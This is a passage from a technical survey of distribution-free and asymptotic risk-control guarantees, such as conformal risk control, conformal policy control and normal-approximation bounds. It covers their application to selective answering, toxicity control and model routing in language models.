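The uncorrected rule's mean harm was close to 0.33, so the 48% is not a failure of the average guarantee. The lack of monotonicity seems to have done little damage here. The exact guarantee for the corrected rule probably didn't apply either, since the top setting's estimated harm of 0.32 exceeded the reduced budget of about 0.29.

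### Stable rules

The bound $D$ holds even for the worst distribution. Most families do better than this worst case, because neighbouring settings give similar results and adding or removing one case hardly changes which setting is chosen. Angelopoulos derives a guarantee from this stability.

The user's rule sees only $n$ cases. It can be compared with a reference rule that sees all $n+1$ cases, including the next one, and keeps expected harm within some limit. The comparison leaves out each of the $n+1$ cases in turn, runs the user's rule on the rest, and records the harm on the case left out. If the average of these harms exceeds the average harm under the reference rule by at most $\beta$ in expectation, the user's rule is *$\beta$-stable*. Its expected harm is then at most the reference rule's plus $\beta$, because under exchangeability the next case is equally likely to be any of those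 left out. A user who knows $\beta$ can aim for $\alpha - \beta$ to guarantee expected harm of at most $\alpha$. For monotone harm, conformal risk control has $\beta = 0$, which gives the original guarantee.

Finding $\beta$ is difficult. Suppose each case's harm changes by at most $L$ per unit of the setting, and the average harm crosses the budget in only one place, with a slope of at least $s$. Then $\beta$ is at most $L/(s(n+1))$. If $L$ is five times $s$, this bound is about 1 percentage point with 500 cases. The result doesn't cover harm that is either 0 or 1, because such harm jumps instead of changing gradually.

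For a system that answers only when it is confident, Angelopoulos proves a bound that does allow jumps. It limits the share of *given* answers that are wrong to

$$\alpha + \frac{2\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one case is left out. With 500 cases and a 5% limit, an average $K$ of 2 adds 0.8 points and an average of 10 adds 3.8. $K$ tends to be small if the confidence scores rank the answers well. If the error rate stays near the limit over a long range of thresholds, a single case can move the threshold a long way.

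Angelopoulos estimates $K$ with the bootstrap, which resamples the calibration cases and repeats the calculation. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that this estimate has no general finite-sample guarantee. The paper also constructs an example with independent cases in which a published rule for language models exceeds its error limit. That rule accepts as many answers as it can while the number of accepted errors, plus one, stays within $\alpha$ times the number of accepted answers.

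Their own method starts from a safe threshold, certified on separate data, and lets the system accept slightly more answers. The safe threshold has a margin

$$\eta = (\text{share of questions answered}) \times (\alpha - \text{error rate among those answers}).$$

The search may then move past at most $h$ calibration cases, where $(1-\alpha)h \le (n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q)$ and $q$ bounds the chance that the safe threshold fails its own check on the calibration sample. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the system answers 40% of questions at the safe threshold with an error rate of 5%, so $\eta = 2\%$. Then $h$ is 7 with 500 calibration cases and 111 with 5,000. The second figure is 2.2% of the sample, and more data would not raise that percentage. The calculation assumes that every added answer could be wrong, so the guarantee is firm but the system can answer few additional questions.

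### Searching from the safe end

Drew Prinster and colleagues change the direction of the search in *Conformal Policy Control*. Their method, generalised conformal risk control, starts from the most cautious setting and lowers caution until the corrected average harm first exceeds the budget. In the counterexample with $p = 8\%$, the setting just below the top has a 0.33% chance of passing, so expected harm is at most 0.03%, however many settings there are.

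This doesn't solve the problem in general. Prinster and colleagues give an example with three cases and four settings, which has these harms when $B = 1$:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The budget is 2/3. Two of the three cases, chosen at random, form the calibration sample, and the third comes next. The rule reserves a harm of 1 for the next case, so the two calibration harms can add up to at most 1. If A comes next, the harms of B and C add up to 1 at settings 1, 2 and 3, so the rule goes down to setting 1, where A suffers a harm of 1. If B comes next, the rule stops at setting 2, and if C comes next, it stops at setting 3. The next case always suffers the maximum harm, because the rule chooses each of settings 1, 2 and 3 only when the case that setting harms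 most is missing from the sample.

The guarantee again depends on stability. If each case's harm changes by at most $K$ per unit change in the setting, and replacing one calibration case moves the chosen setting by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, expected harm is at most $\alpha + K\varepsilon$. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) applies the same search to language models that may decline to answer, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the sample grows.

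Prinster and colleagues tested their version on medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into separate claims, and the system deleted claims with low confidence scores. Harm was the share of remaining claims that were false. The researchers used 70% of about 4,850 questions for calibration and tried 200 thresholds and 20 budgets from 0.5% to 10%. Averaged over 25 random splits, harm stayed within every budget. The method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test or the worst-case repair, and often many more. Learn then Test is designed for a stronger, high-probability guarantee, so some of that difference is expected. The theorem gives little support for the result, because the share of false claims jumps each time the threshold passes a claim's confidence score, which makes $K$ very large.

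### Conformal Policy Control

The method that gives the paper its name applies the same search to the policy itself. It needs a *safe policy* $\pi_0$, whose expected harm is already within budget, and an *optimised policy* $\pi_1$, which performs better but may be dangerous. Both choose actions at random with known probabilities, as a language model does. The user has records of the harm in cases where the safe policy acted.

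**Cap the optimised policy.** For a cap $\beta$, the combined policy takes action $a$ in situation $x$ with probability proportional to

$$\min\big\{\pi_1(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big\}.$$

A very small cap gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy. In between, the cap holds down actions that the optimised policy likes much more than the safe one does. The table shows an invented example with three actions:

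| | Safe policy | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 5$ | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A, harmful in 1% of cases | 90% | 50% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Action B, harmful in 3% | 9% | 45% | 60% | 67% | 30% |
| Action C, harmful in 40% | 1% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 60% |
| Expected harm | 1.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 25% |

**Reweight the calibration harm.** The calibration cases show what happened under the safe policy. To estimate harm under the combined policy, the user gives each case a weight $w_i$, the combined policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the safe policy's. At $\beta = 2$, a case with action C counts 6.7 times. (The weight can exceed the cap because the capped probabilities must be scaled up to add to 1.)

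**Search upwards.** The user raises $\beta$ from its lowest value for as long as

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i H_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha,$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight the next case could have. In the example, suppose 500 calibration cases happen to match the true rates exactly. With a budget of 5%, the left-hand side is 4.8% at $\beta = 1$ and 6.1% at $\beta = 2$, and the search stops near 1.1. Perfect knowledge would have allowed a cap of 2.35. In practice the estimate would also be noisy, as only about five of the 500 cases would involve action C.

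For a language model, the user can't list every possible output to compute the capped probabilities, so the system uses rejection sampling instead. It draws an action from the optimised policy, accepts it with probability $\min\{1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_1\}$, and draws again if it rejects. At $\beta = 1$, it always accepts action A, accepts B 30% of the time and C 1.7% of the time, and needs five draws per accepted action on average. The user can change the budget later without retraining either policy.

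Prinster and colleagues prove that expected harm is at most

$$\alpha + \max\{\alpha,\,B-\alpha\}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the average *relative* change in the cap when one calibration case is replaced. If that change is 1%, a budget of 5% becomes 5.95%. The method doesn't need harm to vary smoothly, because the design of the cap ensures that a 1% change in $\beta$ changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. This is a real advantage over assuming something about the world. But the user still doesn't know $\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute when the data come from several rounds of different policies, so the researchers approximate them.

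The researchers tested the method in three settings. In the first, a model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, which covered robot arms, aircraft noise and medical spending. It began with 48 records and chose ten more. Harm meant choosing a record marked as infeasible, and the researchers assigned these marks artificially so that unusual records were more often infeasible. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% limit while prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without a limit.

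In the second experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that imitates protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. The method held it near the chosen limit, and with limits above 60% the search found slightly better sequences than without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A 60% failure rate is acceptable for proposals that a laboratory will test anyway, but the experiment provides little evidence about how useful a policy remains under a limit of 5%.

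In the third, the researchers used a standard search method to look for the best point on an artificial two-dimensional surface with some infeasible regions. They ran it with and without the cap, at three levels of randomness. With a limit of 40%, the capped version's rate of infeasible choices stayed well below the limit each time, while the uncapped version's rate exceeded it. The capped version also found points that were about as good or better.

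### Changing an existing policy as little as possible

Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, start from a policy that people already use and want to change as little as possible. This baseline policy exceeds the budget, but a fallback policy is available. Harm is 1 if the loss in a case reaches a cutoff and 0 otherwise. A model trained on separate data estimates how much switching to the fallback would lower the probability of harm in each case. The system switches when this estimate is at least a threshold $\tau$.

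If the scores were perfect, no other policy within budget would agree with the baseline more often, because this one would switch to the fallback where doing so prevents the most harm. With estimated scores, the user chooses the highest threshold $\tau$ at which the number of harmful calibration cases, plus one, is at most $\alpha(n+1)$. This is conformal risk control with $-\tau$ as the caution level. Harm doesn't always fall as caution increases, because the fallback sometimes fails where the baseline would have succeeded.

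The excess is nevertheless provably only of order $\log n / n$ if cases are independent, the baseline is above budget, the fallback is below it, and no scores are tied. The proof also requires a *drift condition*: among cases with score $z$, switching must lower the probability of harm by at least $c z^b$ on average, for some constants $c > 0$ and $b \ge 0$. This means that switching must reduce harm on average at every positive score, and that the benefit must not shrink too quickly as the score approaches zero.

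The drift condition helps because, with the cases sorted by score, the total harm tends to go down steadily as the threshold falls, so it crosses the budget at a fairly definite point. Leaving out one case moves the crossing point by about $\log n$ positions on average, and affects only the cases between the old and new points. At $n = 10{,}000$, $\log n/n$ is 0.09 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for $\sqrt{\log m/n}$ with $m = 100$ settings. Both figures leave out constants, and the constant for $\log n/n$ depends on the unknown distribution.

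The guarantee becomes exact if the fallback can never cause harm. Switching to the fallback can then only remove harm, so harm is monotone and exchangeable cases are enough for the guarantee to hold.

Joshi and colleagues tested both situations on chest X-rays. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing, with losses from 0 to 10. Sending home a patient with pneumonia had a loss of 10, and additional testing of a healthy person had a loss of 6. With a cutoff of 7, additional testing can never count as harm. The baseline caused harm in 4% of cases. To meet a budget of 2%, the method reduced this to 2% by switching 6% of patients to additional testing. The average loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63, whereas testing everybody would have raised it to 3.42.

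With lower cutoffs, no action is always harmless. The researchers used a budget of 10% and compared the method with switching patients at random, averaging over 20 splits:

| Cutoff | Harm under baseline | Harm after switching | Patients switched | Patients switched at random for the same harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 10% | 9% | 22% |
| 3 | 19% | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 2 | 24% | 10% | 16% | 19% |

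At these cutoffs, a needless test counts as harm. The baseline was designed to be very cautious, so much of its harm probably came from testing healthy people, and acting less cautiously was the way to reduce that harm.

In the other experiment, the baseline was a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and the fallback was the larger Qwen3-32B, which reasoned at length before answering. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question counted as harm. The large model still got 23.4% wrong, including some questions that the small one presumably got right. With 5,000 calibration questions and an error budget of 30%, the method sent 48% of questions to the large model, compared with 63% under random switching, and used 19% less computation. At budgets of 25% and 35%, it used 12% and 18% less. The error rate matched the budget each time, to the nearest percentage point. Joshi and colleagues say they did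 not verify the conditions of their theorem for this task. Random switching is also easy to beat, because it ignores everything known about the question.

### What is left of "distribution-free"

Some of these guarantees are still fully distribution-free. Without knowing how harm varies with the setting, a user can replace each case's harm with its worst value, subtract $D$ from the budget, or use a fallback that can never do harm. The user does need a safe setting or policy to fall back on, and good grounds for calling it safe.

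The stability and drift results hold for many distributions, but the size of the excess depends on the user's distribution, so they don't give a number that the user could promise to a regulator. They do explain why conformal risk control often stays close to its budget even when harm isn't monotone, and the experiments are consistent with this. The result in Conformal Policy Control depends only partly on the distribution, since its smoothness comes from the design of the policy but its stability depends on the data.

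Learn then Test avoids these conditions by testing the settings directly. It can also provide an average guarantee. Suppose the user tests for an expected harm of 4% with a failure probability of 1%, and falls back on a policy known to be within 4% if nothing passes. Even if every failure meant certain harm, the average would be at most $0.99 \times 4\% + 1\% = 4.96\%$. For 500 independent calibration cases, 100 settings and an average budget of 5%, the methods allow these numbers of harmful cases:

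| Method | Harmful cases allowed |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, valid if harm is monotone | 24 |
| Fixed-sequence testing from the safe end | 10 |
| Bonferroni correction for 100 settings | 5 |
| Budget reduced by $D$ | not possible |

Testing does better than the finite-grid correction because the binomial calculation uses the low rate of harm, while $D$ depends only on the range of the harm. Aldirawi and colleagues also derive corrections that use the variance, which should narrow the gap. With 500 cases, a user who can't assume monotone harm has to give up more than half of the 24 harmful cases that conformal risk control allows. With 10,000 cases, fixed-sequence testing at 4.8% with a failure probability of 0.2% allows about 420, compared with 499 for conformal risk control, so the user gains much less by relying on an unchecked stability condition.

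## Guarantees that hold only as the sample grows

An asymptotic guarantee usually means that the failure probability approaches $\delta$ as the sample grows. It does not bound that probability at a particular sample size, such as 500 cases. Some users accept this because they can then certify policies that many finite-sample bounds cannot, and work on problems that have no usable finite-sample bound.

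### The case for approximation

A firm guarantee can require many cases. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest finite-sample bounds on a mean, adds a margin of $B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the average harm in the calibration sample. At 500 cases this is the 5.5 percentage points that made Vovk's simpler bound unusable. The margin exceeds the whole budget of 5%, so a policy fails even if it does no harm in any of the cases. Even a harmless policy would need 600 cases to pass.

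The margin is wide because it must hold even for the worst distribution with the same range of harm. Reweighting an old policy's records to evaluate a new one increases that range and widens the margin further. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) simulated a treatment for which the best policy improves the average outcome by 0.5. With the constant they used for the spread of the weighted outcomes, Hoeffding's margin stays above 0.5 until the test set has more than 100,000 cases. With a normal approximation for the same estimate, the margin falls to 0.5 at about 7,600 cases. In their experiments, the finite-sample test never found an improvement on the baseline, although at least half of the candidate policies were better.

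Other finite-sample bounds are much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, compared several bounds on simulated systems that answer only when the predicted risk of error is low. In one setting, with 200 calibration cases and an error limit of 10%, the system could answer no cases under Hoeffding's inequality but 54.5% of them under the exact binomial bound. The error rate did not exceed the limit under either bound in 100 trials. If harm is 0 or 1 and the cases are independent, the user can therefore avoid most of the excess caution by using the exact binomial bound, and still have a finite-sample guarantee.

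The argument for approximation is stronger when part of the calculation has to be estimated. Suppose a hospital wants to evaluate a new treatment rule using old records, but nobody recorded how likely each patient was to receive each treatment. The hospital has to fit a model of those probabilities, and without assumptions about how fast the model learns, it can't tell how wrong the model is at a given sample size. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, the error bound for unknown probabilities has an extra term that depends on the product of the errors in two fitted models, one for treatments and one for outcomes. This term is negligible only if the models improve quickly enough as the sample grows.

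### Normal, t-test and bootstrap bounds

For a fixed policy, the normal-approximation bound is

$$\hat R + z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the calibration harms and $z_{1-\delta}$ is a quantile of the normal distribution, 1.645 for $\delta = 5\%$. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent harms roughly follows a bell curve around the expected harm. It falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the expected harm in about 5% of samples.

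In the running example, this bound allows 18 harmful cases. Their share is 3.6% and the margin is 1.37 percentage points, so the bound is 4.97%. With 19 harmful cases, the bound is 5.21%, which is over budget.

The exact binomial calculation allows only 16. The two extra cases come from error in the approximation, because a level with an expected harm of exactly 5% has 18 or fewer harmful cases in 8.6% of samples rather than the intended 5%. A sample with unusually few harmful cases understates both the average harm and the standard deviation, so the margin is too small when the user needs it most. The error shrinks in larger samples. With 5,000 cases, the approximation allows 225 harmful cases and the exact calculation allows 224.

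The t-test version replaces $z_{1-\delta}$ with the slightly larger quantile of Student's t distribution to allow for the uncertainty in $s$. Thomas and colleagues offer it as one form of their safety test, and Chittepu and colleagues use it for language models. The multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.729 with 20 cases, but only to 1.648 with 500, where the user may still allow 18 harmful cases.

The bootstrap avoids the formula for the standard error. A computer draws 500 cases from the calibration sample with replacement, records their average harm, and repeats the process many times. The 95th percentile of these averages is the bound. If 18 of the original cases are harmful, the 95th percentile of the resampled counts is 25, or 5.0%, so the policy just passes. If 19 are harmful, the percentile is 26, or 5.2%, and the policy fails. The bootstrap is useful for quantities whose standard error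 is hard to calculate, such as a quantile. Cho and colleagues consider its error rates well calibrated but find it too slow for large sets of policies.

Resampling does not create new information. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), which limits the performance that language models lose when they reason with less computation, draws repeatedly from a pool of calibration cases and notes that more draws reduce only the error in estimating the pool's own average. Drawing a million times from the 500 cases and entering $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ in the formula would shrink the margin to about 0.03 percentage points, although the average over the 500 cases could easily differ from the expected harm by a whole point.

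Users can often choose between approximate and finite-sample bounds within the same method. *HyPAC* (2026), which divides labelling work between language models and people, can use the normal approximation, Hoeffding's inequality or either of two tighter finite-sample bounds.

### When the sample contains no harm

If none of the calibration cases is harmful, the average harm and the standard deviation are both 0. The normal approximation then adds no margin, so its bound on expected harm is 0, whether the user has 5 cases or 5,000. The t-test and the bootstrap also give a bound of 0, the bootstrap because every resample contains only harmless cases.

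Suppose the budget is 0.1% and a policy's true expected harm is 0.2%. In 37% of samples of 500 cases, the policy does no harm, so the approximate bound is 0 and the policy passes. The failure probability is therefore 37% instead of the 5% the user asked for. The exact binomial bound is 0.6% even when all 500 cases are harmless, so a test that used it would never pass this policy on a sample of that size.

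The theorems behind the approximate methods require a nonzero variance. *PAC Reasoning* states this directly. In *CSPI-MT*, the new policy and the baseline must act differently on a share of cases that does not shrink to zero. But these conditions concern the true distribution, and the sample can still have no variance. In the example above, the true variance is positive, so the theorem applies and the failure probability is right in the limit, but 500 cases are far too few to be close to that limit.

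### One distribution at a time, or all of them at once

An asymptotic guarantee can be pointwise or uniform. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of distributions that the user considers possible. A pointwise guarantee means that, for each distribution $P$ in this set,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\; \mathbb{P}_P\big(R(\hat\lambda_n) > \alpha\big) \le \delta.$$

A uniform guarantee puts the worst distribution inside the limit:

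$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\; \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{P}_P\big(R(\hat\lambda_n) > \alpha\big) \le \delta.$$

The sample size at which the failure probability gets close to $\delta$ can depend on the distribution, which the user doesn't know, if the guarantee is only pointwise. A uniform guarantee means that one sample size is enough for every distribution in the set, even if the theorem doesn't specify it.

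Suppose harm is graded from 0 to 1, the budget is 5%, and a policy does a harm of 0.049 in almost every case but a harm of 1 in one case in 500. Its expected harm is 5.09%, slightly over budget. In 37% of samples of 500 cases, no harm of 1 appears, so every harm is 0.049, the margin is 0, and the policy passes. A sample of 5,000 cases almost certainly contains some harms of 1, and the bound is much more reliable for this policy. But at that sample size, a policy that does a harm of 0.0499 in almost every case and a harm of 1 in one case in 5,000 wrongly passes just as often. The problem disappears for any given policy as the sample grows, but at every sample size some policy wrongly passes in 37% of samples.

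The excess over the budget (the average harm the user will accept) is small here because the maximum harm is only 20 times the budget. It can be much larger if that ratio is in the thousands.

A guarantee that holds only in the limit doesn't bound the error for someone with one sample of 500 cases. If that sample contains no disasters, they also can't tell whether disasters are impossible or just rare. For harm with a known maximum, they can get a uniform guarantee by assuming that the variance is above some fixed level. The Berry–Esseen theorem then bounds the error of the normal approximation at each $n$, by about $B/(2\sigma\sqrt{n})$ when the true standard deviation $\sigma$ is known. In the running example, this bound is 10 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a failure probability of 5%.

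*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* proves a theorem about one distribution at a time. As the sample grows, the estimated harm at every threshold converges to the true harm, so the average harm at the selected threshold ends up within the limit. The paper warns against presenting this as a finite-sample guarantee, and recommends repeatedly splitting the data into calibration and test cases and counting how often harm exceeds the limit. This check works well for ordinary errors, but it cannot detect a rare disaster that is missing from the whole dataset.

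### Choosing a policy under an estimated budget

Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, studies how much a user can achieve when both the benefit and the cost of each policy must be estimated. The main application is eligibility for public health insurance, where the government wants to help as many people as possible without overspending. With harm in place of cost, the problem is to find the policy with the highest average benefit $W(\pi)$ among those with $R(\pi) \le \alpha$.

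Sun defines two goals for a rule that picks a policy $\hat\pi$ from $n$ cases. The rule is *asymptotically feasible* if the probability of choosing an over-budget policy goes to zero as $n$ grows. It is *asymptotically optimal* if, for any fixed margin, the probability that $\hat\pi$ is worse than the best policy within budget by more than that margin goes to zero. Either property can hold pointwise or uniformly.

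Sun proves that no rule can have both properties uniformly if the set of distributions is rich enough. Suppose the budget is 5%, the best policy has an expected harm of exactly 5%, and every other policy within budget is clearly less beneficial. An optimal rule must choose the best policy in almost every large sample. Now suppose this policy's expected harm is 5.1% instead. With 500 cases, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the two distributions produce almost the same samples, and the rule must behave almost identically under both. It therefore usually picks this policy even when it is over budget. With 500,000 cases, the user could tell 5.1% from 5.0%, but not 5.01% from 5.0%.

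Under the theorem, any excess is a failure, however small, and the excess in this argument shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Someone who can tolerate a slight overrun therefore loses little, but meeting a strict legal limit requires giving up some benefit, even in very large samples.

The plug-in rule, which chooses the policy with the highest estimated benefit among those whose estimated cost is within budget, can fail to be feasible and optimal even for a single fixed distribution. Suppose the government sets an income limit for eligibility, everybody benefits, and people in one income range cost nothing. If covering everybody below that range uses up exactly the budget, the best limit is at the top of the range. In about half of all samples, the estimated cost at that point is slightly too low, and the rule sets the limit too high. In the other half,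 the estimate is slightly too high, so the rule sets the limit below the range and excludes everyone in it. A larger sample reduces the overspending but not the lost benefit.

Sun proposes two alternatives. The *mistake-controlling* rule considers only policies whose estimated cost is below the budget by a margin proportional to its standard error. A normal approximation for all the policies together sets the margin, so that the probability of admitting any over-budget policy is at most $\delta$ in the limit. If $\delta$ goes to zero as the sample grows, the rule is uniformly feasible. The *trade-off* rule maximises

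$$\hat W(\pi) - \bar\lambda\,\max\{0,\;\hat R(\pi) - \alpha\},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the price of each unit of overspending. This rule is uniformly optimal, because it may go over budget when the extra benefit is worth the price. For harm to people, the user would have to name an exchange rate between harm and benefit, which a fixed budget avoids.

Sun tested the rules on data from an experiment in Oregon that allocated eligibility for Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, by lottery. Benefit was the increase in the share of people who reported good health. Income limits could vary with the number of children, and the new rule could cost no more per enrollee than the existing one. Sun treated the 10,135 people in the data as the whole population and drew 500 samples of the same size from them:

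| | Plug-in | Mistake-controlling | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in which the chosen policy is over budget | 35.4% | 8% | 79.6% |
| Samples in which it is worse than the best policy within budget | 87.0% | 98.6% | 37.6% |
| Average benefit lost, compared with that policy | 6% | 60% | −2% |
| Average cost per enrollee, compared with the existing rule | −$3 | −$57 | +$105 |

(The paper's text gives 19.4% instead of 35.4% for the plug-in rule.) The mistake-controlling rule had a target failure probability of 5%, and Sun takes the 8% as confirmation of the guarantee. But if the true rate were 5%, 500 samples would rarely produce a figure as high as 8%. So the approximation seems to understate the risk even with 10,000 people. The rule also gave up 60% of the achievable benefit, even though its guarantee is only approximate.

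### Testing several policies with a normal approximation

*CSPI-MT* is a method for policies that treat everyone who scores above a cutoff. It uses 20% of the data to choose candidate cutoffs and tests them on the other 80%. A fitted model of outcomes removes some of the noise from the estimated improvements, which narrows the bounds. A simpler version called CSPI tests only one cutoff.

To test several cutoffs together, the method estimates how strongly their errors are correlated and simulates normal errors with the same correlations. The simulation gives the multiplier that keeps all the bounds valid at once. For ten cutoffs at $\delta = 5\%$, the multiplier is 1.645 if their errors are identical and about 2.57 if they are independent. Neighbouring cutoffs treat nearly the same people, so the correction is often much smaller than Bonferroni's.

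Cho and colleagues compared both versions with the t-test version of high-confidence policy improvement on simulated data and on data from a French experiment with job-search counselling. At $\delta = 5\%$, both versions found a better policy more than twice as often as the t-test version on two simulated datasets, and 50% more often on the French data. In another simulation, where the baseline was the best policy, these methods all kept their error rates within the chosen limit, but choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain, without any test, was wrong more than 80% of the time.

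*Policy Learning with Abstention* also relies on a normal approximation, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of abstention settings. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions at $\delta = 5\%$, the method's error rate stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more cases, it found improvements more often than either the t-test or the finite-sample version of high-confidence policy improvement.

### Learning and testing on the same cases

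These methods still set aside some data for choosing candidates. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, use every case for both purposes. They rely on *stability*, here meaning that a random selection procedure hardly responds to any single case. A procedure is $\varepsilon$-stable if changing one case multiplies the probability of any selection by at most $e^\varepsilon$. The method works as follows:

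1. Compute a lower bound on each candidate's improvement over the baseline for every outcome that must not get worse.
2. Add random noise to the bounds and to the passing threshold, and keep the first few candidates that pass.
3. Recompute the bounds for those candidates at a stricter failure probability $\delta'$.
4. Among the candidates that pass again, return the one with the highest estimated benefit. If none passes, keep the baseline.

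The noise makes the selection stable, so the cases are almost as good as new for the second test. The stricter failure probability is

$$\delta' = (\delta - u)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2} - \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\log(2/u)}{2}}\Big),$$

where the user may choose any $u$ between 0 and $\delta$. With the researchers' settings, $\varepsilon = 0.1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\delta = 10\%$, the best choice gives $\delta' \approx 8.1\%$. Reusing the data therefore costs very little in the second test. The method has a finite-sample version, which adapts to the variance of the outcomes, and an asymptotic one, which uses a normal approximation.

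Cho and colleagues applied both versions to a company's experiment with text messages. They wanted to choose, from 2,949 candidates, a policy that kept more users without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 cases, the finite-sample version found an acceptable policy 99% of the time, compared with at most 34% for data splitting or a Bonferroni correction. The asymptotic version needed far fewer cases. With 1,000 cases, it found an acceptable policy about 50% more often than the best alternative. By 4,000 cases, the Bonferroni correction led to larger gains, because it could choose among all the candidates.

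*SNPL* never returned an unsafe policy in these tests. With 500 cases or fewer, up to 44% of the new policies returned by asymptotic data splitting were unsafe when it used three quarters of the data for selection. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of returned policies that are unsafe, but the result shows how unreliable a normal approximation can be on about a hundred test cases.

Learning from the data probably contributes little to the gains. At the published settings with 12,000 cases, the finite-sample version adds noise with a scale of at least 29 to each bound, while the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Step 2 therefore selects candidates almost at random. This works well for text messages because the researchers had already used more than a million other cases to design good candidates, so a handful picked almost at random is likely to include an acceptable one. Testing ten candidates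 then requires a much smaller correction than testing 2,949.

Simulations in the paper's appendix support this explanation. With 2,500 candidates, *SNPL* found a safe improvement 20% of the time, compared with 54% for Bonferroni and 51% for data splitting that used a quarter of the data for selection. With 500 candidates, the figures were 19%, 63% and 47%. Cho and colleagues designed these simulations to have clearer signals, and they present *SNPL* as a method for noisy data. A user with many poor candidates would do better with one of the other methods.

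### The worst answers of a language model

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a normal approximation to limit the average harm among a model's worst answers. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and a second model scores how toxic each one is. The system keeps the answers that score below a threshold. The harm $H_i$ for prompt $i$ is the worst human rating among the answers kept, or 0 if the system keeps none and declines to respond. Harm is monotone in the threshold because a stricter threshold only removes answers.

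To estimate the risk at a given threshold, the method takes a weighted average of the order statistics:

$$\hat R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,H_{(i)}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

Equal weights give the ordinary average. With 500 prompts, a weight of 1/50 on each of the 50 largest harms gives the average over the worst tenth. Statisticians call such a weighted average an L-statistic. Under suitable conditions, its error approaches a normal distribution, so an approximate upper bound is again the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. For the average over the worst share $1-\beta$ of cases, the standard error is

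$$\frac{1}{(1-\beta)\sqrt{n}}\;\text{sd}\big(\max\{H_i,\,H_{(\lceil n\beta\rceil)}\}\big).$$

Taking the maximum sets every harm below the cutoff equal to the cutoff, because only variation in the tail affects the estimate much. The user then picks a threshold by the rule of Bates and colleagues, using this approximate bound instead of a finite-sample one.

Suppose the worst 50 of 500 harms are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the maximum possible harm is 1. The worst tenth then averages 0.40, and the approximate bound is 0.45. A finite-sample bound from a constant-width band, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band, is 0.81, because the band allows for 6% of all cases, which is most of the worst tenth, to have the maximum harm.

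The normal limit requires harm to have a continuous distribution with no gaps. The proof also assumes that the density stays above some positive level over the whole range and doesn't change too abruptly. If there were a gap near the cutoff, a few more or fewer cases could move the estimated quantile across it, and its error would not follow a bell curve. The application doesn't fit these conditions exactly, because harm is 0 whenever the system declines to respond. This mismatch matters little for the worst tenth as long as the system declines well under 90% of prompts.

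Chen and colleagues' theorem holds only in the limit, although they describe the guarantee as finite-sample in their introduction. The general variance formula in their algorithm also replaces the gaps between neighbouring harms with $1/n$, which is correct only when the harms are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The formula above for the worst cases doesn't have this problem.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 prompts, using 60% for calibration. An existing toxicity model rated the answers in place of people, and versions of it retrained on biased data served as the scoring model. On average, the new method and two finite-sample bounds all kept the risk within the target at $\delta = 5\%$. The new method came closest to the target and needed the fewest attempts to produce an acceptable answer. Its advantage was larger further into the tail. With 6,000 calibration prompts, the constant-width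 band treats 1.75% of cases as having the maximum harm, which is 3.5% of the worst half but 17.5% of the worst tenth.

The researchers repeated the main test only 15 times and reported averages, so the results don't show how often a single calibration exceeded its target. Even a count of those failures would have been of little use, since a method that fails 5% of the time would average less than one failure in 15 runs.

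Chen and colleagues also used the approximation to bound a single quantile of harm. Its variance then depends on the density at that quantile, which is hard to estimate, so they used the bootstrap. But a single quantile doesn't need an approximation, because the stricter rank from the split-sample method works for any distribution. With 6,000 prompts, that rank lies less than one percentage point above the 90th percentile. Chen and colleagues compared their method only with bounds that cover every quantile at once, which makes the finite-sample approach look more conservative than it has to be.

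## What the three guarantees allow on the same data

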